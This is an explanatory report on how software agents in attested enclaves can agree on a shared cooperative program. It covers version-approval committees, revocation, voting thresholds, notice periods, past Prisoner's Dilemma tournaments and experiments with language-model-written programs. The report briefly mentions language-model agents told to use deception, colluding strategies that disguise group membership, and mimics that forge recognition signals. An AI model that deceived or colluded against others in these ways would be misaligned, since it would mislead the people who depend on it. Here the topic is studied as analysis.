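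Lit Protocol, a blockchain project whose service runs in an enclave, has a committee of four signers approve new versions. The signers control a public contract that lists hashes identifying approved software, and any two of them can change the list. A key service releases secret keys to the enclave only if the hash of its software is listed. An unapproved version can start but receives no keys, and approving a version has no effect until someone deploys it. The disk-space agents could use the same arrangement, with a key service holding each disk's key, so that an unapproved version of B could not open B's disk.

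Lit expects its signers to confirm that the software comes from reviewed source code, recompute its hash themselves and review what has changed since the last version. Lit says no single party can push code to its enclave. But Lit controls the contract, so the two signatures protect users from a stolen key or a rogue employee, not from a decision by Lit. Users also depend on Phala, the company behind the key service's contract. Any two of the three signers on Phala's separate committee can approve operating systems for these enclaves.

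A single owner, rather than a committee, can control a public contract. OpenZeppelin (2025) audited one such contract, the registry of approved measurements for Jovay, a blockchain network that uses enclaves to prove its results. The registry's owner can add measurements, remove them or clear the whole list. OpenZeppelin warns that a thief with the owner's key could approve malicious software and break the system's trust model. Recording the list on a blockchain makes such a change visible to everyone but does not prevent it. In part of Jovay's system, a former owner also keeps some permissions after handing over control, and the designers assume that this person will stay honest.

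### From a developer's key to a vote

Secret Network, a blockchain whose programs (called smart contracts) run in SGX enclaves, has used both a developer's key and a vote to approve new versions. The enclaves share a secret seed that protects the contracts' data, and each enclave keeps an encrypted copy of the seed on disk. In 2020, the developer, SCRT Labs, let any enclave signed with SCRT Labs' key decrypt that copy.

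This made upgrades easy, because each new version could read the old version's file. SCRT Labs' *Request for Feedback* explained in October 2023 that tying the seed to exact code would have delayed the launch by at least six months. A reply in the forum thread *Tradeoffs Discussion* adds that the team had planned to do this but realised that a faulty handover between versions could disable the network.

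The drawback was that SCRT Labs could have signed a program that revealed the seed, run it privately and decrypted everything. SCRT Labs acknowledged this power and denied having used it. Token holders voted on upgrades, but the enclaves did not check the result, so the vote could not have prevented such a program from running.

Version 1.18, released in April 2025, tied the seed to exact code. *Migrating from MRSIGNER to MRENCLAVE sealing* describes how a new version now gets the seed:

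1. After a successful vote, someone submits a transaction that contains the new version's measurement.
2. The network's nodes discard the transaction if the vote did not approve that version.
3. The validators, who run the machines that confirm blocks, sign a block that contains the transaction.
4. The old enclave sees the signed block and records the measurement as its permitted successor.
5. The new enclave receives the seed if its measurement matches, and encrypts it so that only the new code can read it.

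An attacker could try to fake the vote by starting a private network with the official software, holding most of its voting power and approving a malicious version there. The attacker would then copy encrypted files between the private network and the real one. To prevent this, the developers put all the encrypted data in a single file, so that nobody can mix parts from two networks. Neither enclave reveals its encryption key during the handover.

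The steps above fail if the new version has a bug that stops the network, because nobody can then vote on a repair. In that case, validators can sign the repaired version's measurement by hand and pass it to the old enclave. According to *Secret Network v 1.18*, the old enclave accepts signatures from validators with 66% of the voting power, or from 11 of 25 validators whose names are written into the code. The developers added the list of 25 in case validators with over 34% of the voting power were unwilling or unable to help.

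The design from late 2024 had required both 66% of the voting power and some listed validators. Requiring only one of these makes a rescue easier, but it also lets 11 validators release the seed however little voting power they have. They would not have to wait for a breakdown, since the developers planned to test the procedure on the live network without interrupting it.

At first, SCRT Labs could veto any new version, because each one still needed its signature. Secret Network (2026) announced in its January roadmap that release 1.24 would drop this requirement as redundant and "unnecessarily centralizing". The signature was redundant for ordinary upgrades if voters reviewed the code themselves, but for emergency upgrades it was a check on the 11 validators.

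### Carrying saved data to a new version

The seed is an example of data that has to survive an update. *Attestable Software Versioning for Stateful Confidential Computing* (Castes and Bugnion, 2022) proposes a general method for moving such data when users do not trust the operator. A software editor publishes the source code and reproducible builds but never has access to the data. The operator runs the service and decides when to upgrade, but must first add the new version's measurement to a public list, W, from which nobody can delete entries.

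Each enclave also carries a history, H, of the versions that led to it. The history is part of the enclave's measured memory, so users can check it through attestation. An enclave A hands its data to an enclave B only if

H_A ⊂ H_B and H_B ⊂ W.

Here ⊂ means that everything in the first list also appears in the second, in the same order. Suppose W is [M1, M3, M4, M5] and A's history is [M1, M3, M4]. A will hand its data to an enclave with the history [M1, M3, M4, M5]. It will refuse one with the history [M1, M4, M5], because users could not tell from that history that version 3 once held their data. It will also refuse any version that the operator has not made public.

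This prevents secret handovers, but the operator can still add a harmful version to the list and move the data to it. Castes and Bugnion assume that published software contains no back door, and that anyone who examined the published files would notice a breach. A user who discovers a breach can stop sending new data, but the harmful version already has the old data. Castes and Bugnion therefore also allow a stricter arrangement in which users approve each version themselves.

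The messaging app Signal had already done something similar. When Signal upgrades the enclave that stores users' recovery keys, each user's app has to move its own keys to the new version, so each user can refuse an upgrade without blocking it for anyone else. This is possible because the keys belong to separate people. Secret Network's contracts all depend on one seed, so its users have to decide together.

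The table compares the approvers. "Captured" means that an attacker controls enough keys or votes to approve code.

| Approver | Who can add code | Who can block it | Notice for others | What a captured approver could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's key | The key holder | Nobody | None | Sign a defector that every agent accepts |
| Decent verifier | Whoever its code requires | Those whose signatures it needs | Set by its code | Approve a defector for the services it covers |
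| Lit's committee | Any 2 of 4 signers | Any 3 of 4 | None after approval | Release secret keys to malicious code |
| Jovay's registry | One owner | Nobody | Changes are public once made | Approve malicious code or clear the list |
| Secret Network, normal upgrade | Voters and validators, with SCRT Labs' signature until its planned removal | Enough voters or validators, and SCRT Labs while its signature counts | Usually the voting period | Obtain the seed and decrypt the contracts' data |
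| Secret Network, emergency | 66% of voting power, or 11 of 25 listed validators | Over 34% of voting power together with 15 of the 25 | None fixed | Obtain the seed, as above |
| Castes and Bugnion's public list | The operator | Users, if they approve versions themselves | A public entry before data moves | Move existing data to a harmful version |

### Removing a version

An approver also has to remove programs that an update has replaced or that turn out to be unsafe. Lit leaves old versions on its list until two signers remove them, so it can return to the previous version without a new approval if an update fails. But a flawed old version will keep receiving keys until the signers remove it.

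Castes and Bugnion's rule makes it harder to return to an earlier version. Once version 5 has the data, it will not send the data back to the version 4 enclave, whose history does not include version 5. This protects users from an operator who wants to exploit an old flaw, but the operator then needs another approved handover to recover from a bad update.

Removing a version can leave one agent cooperating alone. If the approver removes A's version and only B receives the new list, B defects while A still cooperates. Requiring both agents to use the same edition of the list prevents this too. An agent that has the new list should also check it for its own measurement and defect if the measurement is missing, because its partners will no longer cooperate with it.

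In Decent's design, programs called revokers handle removals. A revoker publishes a list of banned code hashes, which the agents download regularly. An agent that gets no reply from the revoker shuts down, because otherwise the machine's owner could keep a banned program in use by blocking the downloads. But this means anyone who can take a lone revoker offline can stop every agent that depends on it. Zheng and Arden suggest running several revokers that share their list through a blockchain. Their prototype did not include revokers.

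Some bans need no human judgement. If an enclave's private key has leaked, anyone could submit it as proof, and the revoker could ban the program automatically. Bans on revokers are harder. If two revokers ban each other, the agents cannot tell which ban to follow, and ignoring a dishonest revoker's whole list might readmit programs it had rightly banned. Zheng and Arden therefore do not let agents ban revokers while the system is running. As a result, a captured revoker could keep honest programs out until the owners restarted the system with a new list.

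Even removing a measurement can fail for technical reasons. OpenZeppelin found that Jovay's registry searched its list entry by entry when the owner deleted a measurement. If the list were long enough, the search could have exceeded the blockchain's limit on computation, causing the deletion to fail. Jovay's developers have since fixed this.

### Majority or unanimous approval

When several owners share the job of approving programs, they have to decide how many must agree. Suppose five owners run version 1 and each pair meets once, so each owner earns 8. Any three owners can add a program to everyone's list. Three of them approve version 2, which cooperates only with agents that belong to those three. The other two owners' agents find version 2 on their lists and cooperate with it, but it defects against them.

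| | Everyone runs version 1 | The majority switches to version 2 | The minority leaves before the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each majority owner | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Each minority owner | 8 | −1 | 2 |

Each majority owner gains one point from each of the two minority owners. Each minority owner loses three points to each of the three majority owners. Installing version 2 would not help the minority, because their copies would still cooperate with the majority's agents and get nothing in return.

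A unanimous vote would prevent this, since the minority would vote against version 2. But it would let any one owner block a security patch, perhaps to win better terms. An owner could also block a patch by accident, for example by losing a key. If each owner has a 95% chance of responding in time, independently of the others, all five respond 77% of the time. With 25 owners, the figure falls to 28%.

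Most committees require more than one signer but not all of them. If k of n signers can approve a program, an attacker needs k signers to add a bad one and n − k + 1 to block a good one. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other. With Lit's four signers, an attacker needs two to add a program and three to block one. If the rule changed to three of four, the numbers would swap. A larger committee can make both attacks harder, but only if its members are independent and each reviews the code.

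The best threshold, like the best allowlist length, depends on how much harm exploitation would do. Owners who share spare disk space may prefer a low threshold that lets patches through quickly, while those who guard trade secrets may prefer a higher one.

Secret Network had a dispute of this kind in 2026, over money instead of enclave secrets. SCRT Labs announced that it would stop supporting the network on 1 September. The foundation that promotes the network responded with a *Signaling Proposal* to continue without SCRT Labs. The proposal included taking over tokens linked to SCRT Labs to fund development and compensate the victims of a hack. If SCRT Labs refused, the foundation would pursue the decision "through other means". SCRT Labs voted "No with Veto" and later explained that it objected to losing its tokens, not to continuing the network.

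Lisa Loud, who had led the foundation, then proposed issuing new tokens instead. Under Loud's *Secret^3* (2026), existing holders would keep all their tokens, which would make up about 25.1% of the enlarged supply. The rest would pay for developers, validators, compensation and other costs. Loud argued that holders would otherwise keep "100% of something abandoned". One large holder replied that it was unfair to make holders pay for a hack they had not caused.

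The two sides also disagreed about who could block proposals. Loud (2026) warned in *Community Continuance of Secret Network (L1)* that concentrated holdings could defeat a proposal that the community supported. SCRT Labs replied in the same thread that it held less than 10% of the tokens, far less than a controlling share.

Both could be right, because someone with a small share of the tokens can block a proposal when most other holders do not vote. Secret Network runs on software called Cosmos, whose default rules reject a proposal if more than about a third of the votes cast are "No with Veto". Secret Network (2025) recorded about 70.9 million votes on version 1.18. At that turnout, 23.7 million veto votes would be enough, which is 6.5% of the 362 million tokens that existed when Loud wrote.

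A community vote might not have been enough to install the new code either. Loud estimated that about 7 of 16 people with signing powers would also have to support the plan, though the exact threshold still needed checking.

### Notice and the right to leave

A minority can protect itself without a veto if it learns of a bad version in time to leave. In the five-owner example, the two minority owners could remove version 2 from their lists before the majority installs it. Each minority owner would then earn 2 instead of −1, and each majority owner would earn 4, less than the 8 they had at the start. If the majority expects the minority to leave, it has no reason to approve version 2.

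A timelock can provide this notice. It is a contract that delays an approved change for a fixed period so that others can examine it first. In Phala's *On-chain Governance Model*, changes to the list of approved measurements pass through both a committee and a timelock. But Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* describes both as optional, though recommended for live systems. In the simplest setup, a single administrator makes changes that take effect immediately. Lit uses a committee without a timelock, so its users get no guaranteed time to react.

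Votes also give some notice, though it can be very short. Secret Network's vote on version 1.18, which changed who could control the seed, lasted 24 hours, although the community had discussed the idea since 2023. The vote on version 1.21 lasted the usual seven days. Loud's plan also had a seven-day vote, according to *Upcoming Secret Network 1.26 Upgrade* (2026), but the vote was due to close at 13:55 on 18 August and the upgrade was due at 14:00. Holders who wanted to leave if the plan passed would have had five minutes to do so.

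Long notice periods delay urgent repairs. Secret Network's vote on version 1.20, which fixed recently disclosed flaws, also took 24 hours. If a flaw is still secret, announcing the repair may help attackers find it. ZKsync, another blockchain project, has an emergency board that can install a patch without the usual vote. ZKsync Security Council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) explains that the board may do this before the flaw becomes public. This is faster, but users have to trust that the board is installing a real patch.

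Some projects separate the power to stop a change from the power to make one. The Ethereum Name Service, which assigns readable names to blockchain addresses, has a security council in which any four of eight members can cancel a proposal but cannot introduce one. Attackers who took control of this council could block patches but not add a harmful program. The council's powers were also temporary. *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, a 2026 proposal by avsa.eth to extend them for two years beyond July 2026, was rejected.

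Agents could combine these approaches by delaying additions and making removals immediate. The approver could then remove a version as soon as it discovers a flaw, but that version's users would earn 0 until a replacement had passed the notice period. With a seven-day delay and one encounter a day, each owner in a pair would lose 14 points, which may be too much if few partners are likely to exploit the flaw.

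The right to leave also does little for owners who cannot take their data with them. In reply to SCRT Labs' 2023 proposal, a forum member suggested that individual contracts could refuse to move to a new version of Secret Network, which would protect their users even if the developers and most validators supported a harmful update. SCRT Labs liked the idea but pointed out that a new enclave with the seed could do anything. The network would need a completely different encryption system to let one contract keep its data out of an update.

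Lit's customers can leave by running the software themselves. They then control their own approval contract, can add a timelock, and can keep a version they have reviewed for as long as they like. This works well for a customer that needs only its own copy of the service, but an agent that depends on cooperation also needs partners. If A's owner keeps version 1 after everyone else has removed it from their lists, A is safe from a bad update but earns 0 from every encounter.

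## How do independent parties settle on one standard program?

Approval rules help owners who already share a program or a list. Owners who have never dealt with one another must first choose a standard program, meaning a program or set of programs that they all run and recognise. They may disagree about its terms, but the choice is difficult even if they care only about choosing the same one. Any clique-bot is in equilibrium with a copy of itself, so theory alone doesn't single one out. Duclaux and colleagues point out that even where cooperative equilibria exist, we still need to explain how players coordinate on one.

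### Choosing without talking

Suppose there are n equally good clique-bots, and A's and B's owners each pick one at random without communicating. They pick the same one with probability 1/n. Each owner gets 2 if the programs match and 0 otherwise, so each expects 2/n. With ten candidates, that is 0.2 instead of the 2 each would get with a shared program. The real number of candidates is much larger, because adding a space or comment can create another one.

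Writing a new program that lists all ten would not help, because none of the ten would list it in return.

Trying again after a mismatch helps, but slowly. If both owners pick at random from a list of ten programs each time, they need ten attempts on average to match. If one keeps the same program while the other works through the list, the average falls to 5.5, but the owners would have to know which of them should keep the same program and which should search. If both work through the list in the same order from different starting points, they never match.

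### Agreeing on a hash

Settling on a program is much easier if the two owners can talk. A's owner sends B's owner the hash of a program, and both load that program. If they propose different hashes at the same moment, they can use a simple rule to choose, such as taking the smaller hash.

This agreement is self-enforcing because if an owner runs any other program, its measurement won't match. In the base game, by contrast, B's owner could break a promise to cooperate and earn 3. The owners should still read the program before agreeing to it, in case it accepts instructions after launch.

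Talking in pairs does not work well for a large population. A thousand owners form 499,500 pairs, and an owner might end up with a different program for each partner. If a public registry names one hash as the default, each owner needs only one lookup. The registry doesn't have to enforce its choice, because an owner who ignores it finds no partners. Owners must still coordinate on which registry to consult, but this is easier if there are few registries and one is much better known than the others.

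Without a registry, strangers can still choose the same program if one option is obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner they could not talk to. Of 42 people, 36 said heads. Two people drawn from this group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. With a payoff of 2 for a match, each would earn about 1.5 on average instead of 1.

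The example program in a widely used software library might be an obvious default for agents. The program with the smallest hash also seems like a neutral choice, but only if the list of candidates is fixed. Otherwise anyone can add comments to a program until its hash is the smallest, and owners who looked on different days would choose different programs.

### What a failed match costs

An owner does not need to be confident of finding a match before running a clique-bot. The table compares the clique-bot's payoffs with those of a program that always defects.

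| Opponent | Clique-bot earns | Always-defect program earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 |
| A different clique-bot | 0 | 0 |
| The same clique-bot | 2 | 0 |

The clique-bot never earns less than a defector and sometimes earns more, so its owner has no reason to fear exploitation if attestation works. The danger is that it will find no match and earn no more than a defector.

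Checking attestations does cost something. Let c be the cost per encounter, and let p be the probability that the opponent runs the same program. Against opponents that otherwise defect, the clique-bot expects 2p − c, while a plain defector earns 0. Running the clique-bot is worthwhile if

p > c/2.

When c = 0.1, checking breaks even for an owner at a 5% chance of a match. Owners who choose at random among n candidates have a 1/n chance of matching, so checking is worthwhile only if there are fewer than 20 candidates. With ten candidates, each owner's expected gain from checking is 0.2, or 0.1 after subtracting c.

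The comparison assumes that opponents treat a clique-bot and a plain defector alike. But somebody could write a program that cooperates with plain defectors and defects against one particular clique-bot. Glass (2026) uses this kind of possibility in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* to argue that no strategy is best against every conceivable opponent, because another strategy can always recognise that exact strategy and respond to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, such a program would lose a point whenever it met a plain defector, so few owners would have a reason to run it.

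### Why the larger group grows

When agents meet in random pairs, a clique-bot's chance of meeting another member of its group is the group's share of the population, a. Each member therefore earns 2a on average, or 2a − c after the deduction for checking. If everyone else defects, the group gains only if its share exceeds c/2, or 5% in the example above.

Suppose 60% of owners run one clique-bot and 40% run another. Before costs, members of the larger group earn 1.2 per encounter and members of the smaller group earn 0.8. An owner in the smaller group therefore gains 0.4 per encounter by switching programs, and each switch makes the larger group more attractive to the remaining owners.

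The next table shows how quickly this could happen if each group's next share is proportional to its current share times one plus its average earnings.

| Round | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% |
| 3 | 79% | 21% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% |

Two groups of equal size would stay equal until chance put one ahead. With three groups at 40%, 35% and 25%, the middle group also grows at first, because its members earn 0.70 and the population average is 0.69. It starts to shrink once the largest group pulls further ahead.

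Splitting into groups can also eliminate cooperation. Suppose 40% of owners run clique-bots, split equally among ten versions, and the other 60% always defect. Each version has a 4% share, so its users earn 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02. Defectors earn more, so all ten groups shrink. If the same owners had all run one version, they would have earned 0.7 each. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of clique-bots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques", but in this example the defectors outcompete every clique.

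The clique-bots could survive if checking cost less. For instance, an agent could defect without checking whenever an opponent presents no attestation. If plain defectors never present one, the agent would pay for checking in only 40% of its encounters, at an average cost of 0.04 per encounter, and the ten small groups would each earn 0.04 instead of losing money.

Glass found a similar contest between rival standards among nine strategies written in ordinary English. In the game, one player reads the other's strategy and then either shares a sum of money equally or keeps it all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 decides what each strategy would do. Two strategies share with cooperators and punish defectors, but they differ in how they treat players who share with everyone. "Cooperation coalition" punishes such players for subsidising defectors, while "Chivalry" punishes anyone who would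 take from them, so the two strategies punish each other.

Glass then calculated how the mix of strategies would change if the more successful ones spread, starting from 2,000 random mixes. With strong selection, Cooperation coalition survived and Chivalry almost disappeared in about 80% of cases. In the rest, the reverse happened. Total welfare in the two final populations differed by only 0.3%, so the outcome depended on the starting mix and hardly at all on which norm was better for everyone. To prevail, Chivalry needed an initial share of roughly 1.3 times its rival's share plus 10 percentage points.

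This result depends on who writes the strategies. The outcome that favoured Chivalry was no longer stable when about 11% of authors cared only about total welfare and the rest cared only about their own payoffs. A few authors with broader aims could therefore help a population settle on one standard, though not necessarily the one they expect.

### Inertia and bandwagons

Economists have studied the same problem in technical standards, where a product is worth more if other people use compatible ones. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether an industry could remain stuck with one standard when a better one was available. They found that it could not if all firms had the same preferences and everyone knew this.

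Their reasoning applies to the earlier example of an improved clique-bot, which pays 2.2 if everyone adopts it, compared with 2 for the old version. Suppose ten owners decide in turn, each choice is final, and only the payoffs after the last decision matter:

1. If the first nine owners have switched, the tenth will switch too, because staying with the old version would leave it without partners.
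2. The ninth owner can foresee this, so it will switch if the first eight have.
3. The same argument works back to the first owner, who can switch knowing that everyone else will follow.

The argument fails when owners are unsure of one another's preferences. Suppose A's owner would gain the extra 0.2 from the new version but does not know whether B's owner would follow. If B's owner follows with probability p, switching earns A's owner 2.2 in that case and 0.2 otherwise, or 2p + 0.2 on average. Waiting earns 2 if B's owner also waits, so A's owner should switch first only if p is above 0.9.

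If B's owner is in the same position, each would switch after the other but neither will go first, so both keep the old version. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. A firm keen enough to switch first can start a bandwagon. Farrell and Saloner also found that communication removes the inertia when both firms want to switch, but can increase it when they disagree.

The order of decisions matters less if owners can make conditional promises. A registry could record an owner's promise to switch on a certain date if enough others sign up. In the earlier population example, a promise that takes effect only above 90% would keep signers from earning less than they did before the update.

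In 1986, Farrell and Saloner modeled a market in which users arrive over time and the old standard has an installed base. They showed that announcing a new product before it is available can affect which standard wins, because some users wait for it instead of joining the old one. Publishing a future program's hash and starting date could likewise lead agents' owners to wait. But users can also adopt a new standard too quickly, leaving users of the old one without partners, even when the change makes the population as a whole worse off.

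### The secret handshake

A small group could start by cooperating only among its own members, without having to persuade everyone at once. *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games: Darwin, Nash and the Secret Handshake* (1990), by the economist Arthur Robson, describes how such a group might spread. In a population of defectors, a few mutants give a signal, cooperate with anyone who returns it, and defect against everyone else. They earn as much as the defectors when they meet defectors, and more when they meet one another.

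In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the handshake's advantage is temporary because another mutant can learn the signal and defect after giving it. The table shows average earnings when 10% of the population uses the handshake honestly, 1% mimics it, and 89% always defects. It also shows earnings when clique-bots check measurements instead, without subtracting the cost of checking.

| Type | Earnings with a signal that anyone can copy | Earnings with genuine attestation |
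|---|---|---|
| Honest group (10%) | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Mimics (1%) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Plain defectors (89%) | 0 | 0 |

If mimics can copy the honest group's signal, they earn more than the group does, so they spread and cooperation collapses. Under attestation, a mimic must either run the approved program, which cooperates with its copies, or run another program, which has a different measurement. Reusing an attestation from a past encounter also fails, so the mimic would have to forge one or exploit something the measurement leaves out.

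Robson also considered coordination games, in which players do best by making the same choice. In these games, the handshake can permanently move a population from a worse outcome to a better one, because a mimic gains nothing by giving the signal and then choosing differently. Reliable attestation turns the choice between a clique-bot and a plain defector into a coordination game, since nobody can profit by pretending to be a clique-bot.

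### Recognition by moves in 2004

In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton used a handshake to win a contest that recreated political scientist Robert Axelrod's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. The programs could not read one another's code. The University of Southampton's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* explains that noise meant players could misinterpret moves.

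A Southampton team submitted 60 of the 223 entries in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, according to *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*. The entries were slight variations on one design and recognised one another by a known series of five to ten moves. The team's own paper, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), confirms that the programs made these pre-arranged moves at the start of each interaction.

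When two Southampton programs recognised each other, one sacrificed its own score so that the other could score highly. When they met an outsider, they defected to keep its score down. According to a report quoted in the discussion thread *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD* (2004), Southampton took the top three places but also had many entries at the bottom of the table.

The result shows that recognition can give a group a large advantage, even when the group makes up only 27% of the field. It is weaker evidence that independent owners would form such a group. One team wrote all 60 programs, so it could accept many terrible scores in exchange for a few excellent ones. If the programs had had separate owners, the owner of a sacrificed program would have had a strong reason to withdraw it. Clique-bots do not require this sacrifice, because two copies that play each other earn the same score.

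The handshake could also be copied. A participant in the discussion thread suggested writing a program that imitated one of Southampton's winners. That program could have made the opening moves and then let the sacrificial programs raise its score.

Organisers would have difficulty excluding such groups by inspecting the entries. Slany, who entered a group strategy called CosaNostra in a 1988 contest, describes strategies that hide their membership of a group. Recognising disguised colluding strategies is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly in every case. A measurement check avoids this problem because it only tests whether a program is on a list.

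### Visible source code in 2013

Members of the online forum LessWrong held a tournament in 2013 that was much closer to a program game. The 21 entries, written in the language Scheme, each played one round against every other entry. In each round, a program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. The prize was half a bitcoin.

Before the deadline, one participant proposed that programs should cooperate if the first 117 characters of their code matched, which would have allowed different strategies to share a common opening. Another participant objected that later code might change what the opening did, letting a defector pass the test. Comparing the whole program prevents this, but the rules made it unlikely that two identical programs would meet. Each person could submit only one entry, nobody could copy another entrant's code, and programs did not play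 against themselves.

The three highest-scoring programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Glass cites this as evidence that the programs' attempts to analyse one another failed badly. However, luck strongly affected the ranking. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* includes a commenter's averages from another 100 runs, which had a different winner.

| Entrant | Behaviour | Original score | Average over 100 reruns |
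|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Random, usually defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Random | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Defected in every original game | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated only with the three programs that always cooperated | 33 | 37.08 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

The reruns don't support the idea that choosing at random was the best strategy, but they don't show much successful cooperation either. The top two programs on average had defected against nearly everyone in the original tournament.

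Some entries looked for fragments of text in their opponents' code, with poor results. The program that finished last cooperated with selbram's because it found the word "quine" in the code, and selbram's program defected. Another entrant, whose program tried to recognise itself, later invited future players to put the token "LightninRoy" in their source code, which any defector could also have done.

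Three entrants also submitted programs that always cooperated, and one commenter described the three as identical. Independent programmers can evidently arrive at the same design when it is simple enough, though any defector could exploit this one.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write and rewrite programs for these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 write Python programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some agents were told to maximise their scores, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped. Each of the ten runs had ten rounds of programming, and in each round the new programs played ten moves. Each agent saw its opponent's previous program before writing its own, and the programs could also read each other's current code.

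Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report exact matching among the programs' strategies. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round of programming. Later programs relied more on past moves, and many were variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. In a repeated game, tit-for-tat lets two different programs cooperate without recognising each other's code, so the agents had less need for a clique-bot than they would in a single encounter.

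Exact matching was also difficult because both agents wrote their new programs at the same time. If each had copied the other's previous program, they would have swapped programs and still failed to match.

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code. They chose similarity because they considered exact matching too fragile without extensive coordination. Two agents independently wrote programs, which then played 20 moves. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After both had cooperated on a move, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

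These numbers are weak evidence of how well the programs recognised similar code, because the instructions also suggested that they start by cooperating and fall back on tit-for-tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Two tit-for-tat programs would cooperate throughout without comparing any code.

Glass's tournament could not test exact matching either, because its ban on collusion effectively ruled out secret handshakes. So the experiments don't show whether language models would adopt one exact program if they could first agree on its hash.

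Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to such an agreement in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. They had OpenAI's o4-mini read one player's program and rewrite the other's, alternating between the two players and keeping the program it read fixed. Taking turns avoids the problem of two agents swapping programs.

In each of three test games, both players chose one of three actions and received the same payoff. In one game, two combinations of actions each paid 10, the highest payoff, so the players had to settle on the same one. Some of the other combinations carried a penalty. The programs reached one of the best combinations after a single update, and they also found the best outcome in the other two games. Results were much less stable in a more complex game where two players had to move around a grid and collect food together.

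The programs coordinated because the model read the other player's code while writing each one, and they did not need to inspect that code during play. This was safe because both players always received the same payoff, so neither could gain by changing its program after the other had adapted to it, or by holding out for a combination that favoured itself.

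## Whose terms does the standard program contain?

Two owners who can talk can easily agree to run the same program, but they may want different ones. The standard programs discussed so far give each owner 2 points. A program's terms can also favour one side, and matching enforces those terms just as firmly.

### Many divisions are stable

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 3. If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, A's owner earns 3q − p on average and B's owner earns 3p − q. A program can therefore set how the points are divided between the owners by fixing how often each agent cooperates.

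| Program | A cooperates | B cooperates | A's owner earns | B's owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Always | Always | 2 | 2 |
| X | 2/3 of the time | Always | 2.33 | 1 |
| Y | Always | 2/3 of the time | 1 | 2.33 |
| Most favourable to A | 1/3 of the time | Always | 2.67 | 0 |
| Wasteful | 1/2 of the time | 1/2 of the time | 1 | 1 |

In X, for example, both agents cooperate in two-thirds of encounters and A defects alone in the other third. The random choice between these outcomes has to happen inside the enclave, because an owner who could pick the random numbers would make its agent defect every time.

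A theorem that Tennenholtz proved in 2004 implies that all five programs can be equilibria. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* restates it, a program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs if and only if they are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of the players' strategies produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In this game the minimax payoff is 0, the payoff from mutual defection.

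Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar result for repeated games that was common knowledge among them before anyone published it. The proof extends the argument for the clique-bot:

1. Each program compares the other program with itself. If they match, it plays its part in the agreed outcome. If they differ, it plays whatever holds the other party to its minimax payoff, which here means defecting.
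2. If both owners submit X, A's owner earns 2.33 and B's owner earns 1. As with the clique-bot, an owner who deviates alone earns at most 0, so both keep X.
3. No equilibrium can pay a party less than 0, because that party could switch to a program that always defects.

The two copies of X behave differently, so each must know whether it is acting for A or B. As with merged programs, each agent can include its role in its attestation. If both claim the favoured role, they defect.

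*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to outcomes that require a shared lottery. In one of its games, two players choose whether to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. When the players randomise separately, the best equal result is an average of about 3.1 each. When a shared coin toss decides who relinquishes, each averages 5.

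The players can make this toss without a referee. Each submits a random number between 0 and 1 with its program, and the programs add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If one player's number is truly random, so is the result, whatever number the other player submits. The Prisoner's Dilemma here doesn't need a shared lottery, because the players can produce every feasible division by randomizing separately.

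The theorem shows which divisions would be stable but gives the owners no way to choose one. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect the buyer and seller to manage this if the two can talk first. Talking helps less when the two sides prefer different contracts.

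### When each side has a favourite

Suppose A's owner wants X, B's owner wants Y, and each must submit one of them without seeing the other's choice.

| | B's owner submits X | B's owner submits Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A's owner submits X** | 2.33, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A's owner submits Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 2.33 |

In two equilibria, the owners submit the same program, and each owner prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, each owner submits its favourite with probability 0.7. A's owner then expects 0.3 × 2.33 = 0.7 from submitting X and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from submitting Y, so it has no reason to change. The same is true for B's owner.

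The programs match only 42% of the time. In 49% of cases both owners submit their own favourites, and in the remaining 9% both give way, so A's owner submits Y and B's owner submits X. Each owner expects 0.7 points, less than the 1 point it would get from the worse of the two deals.

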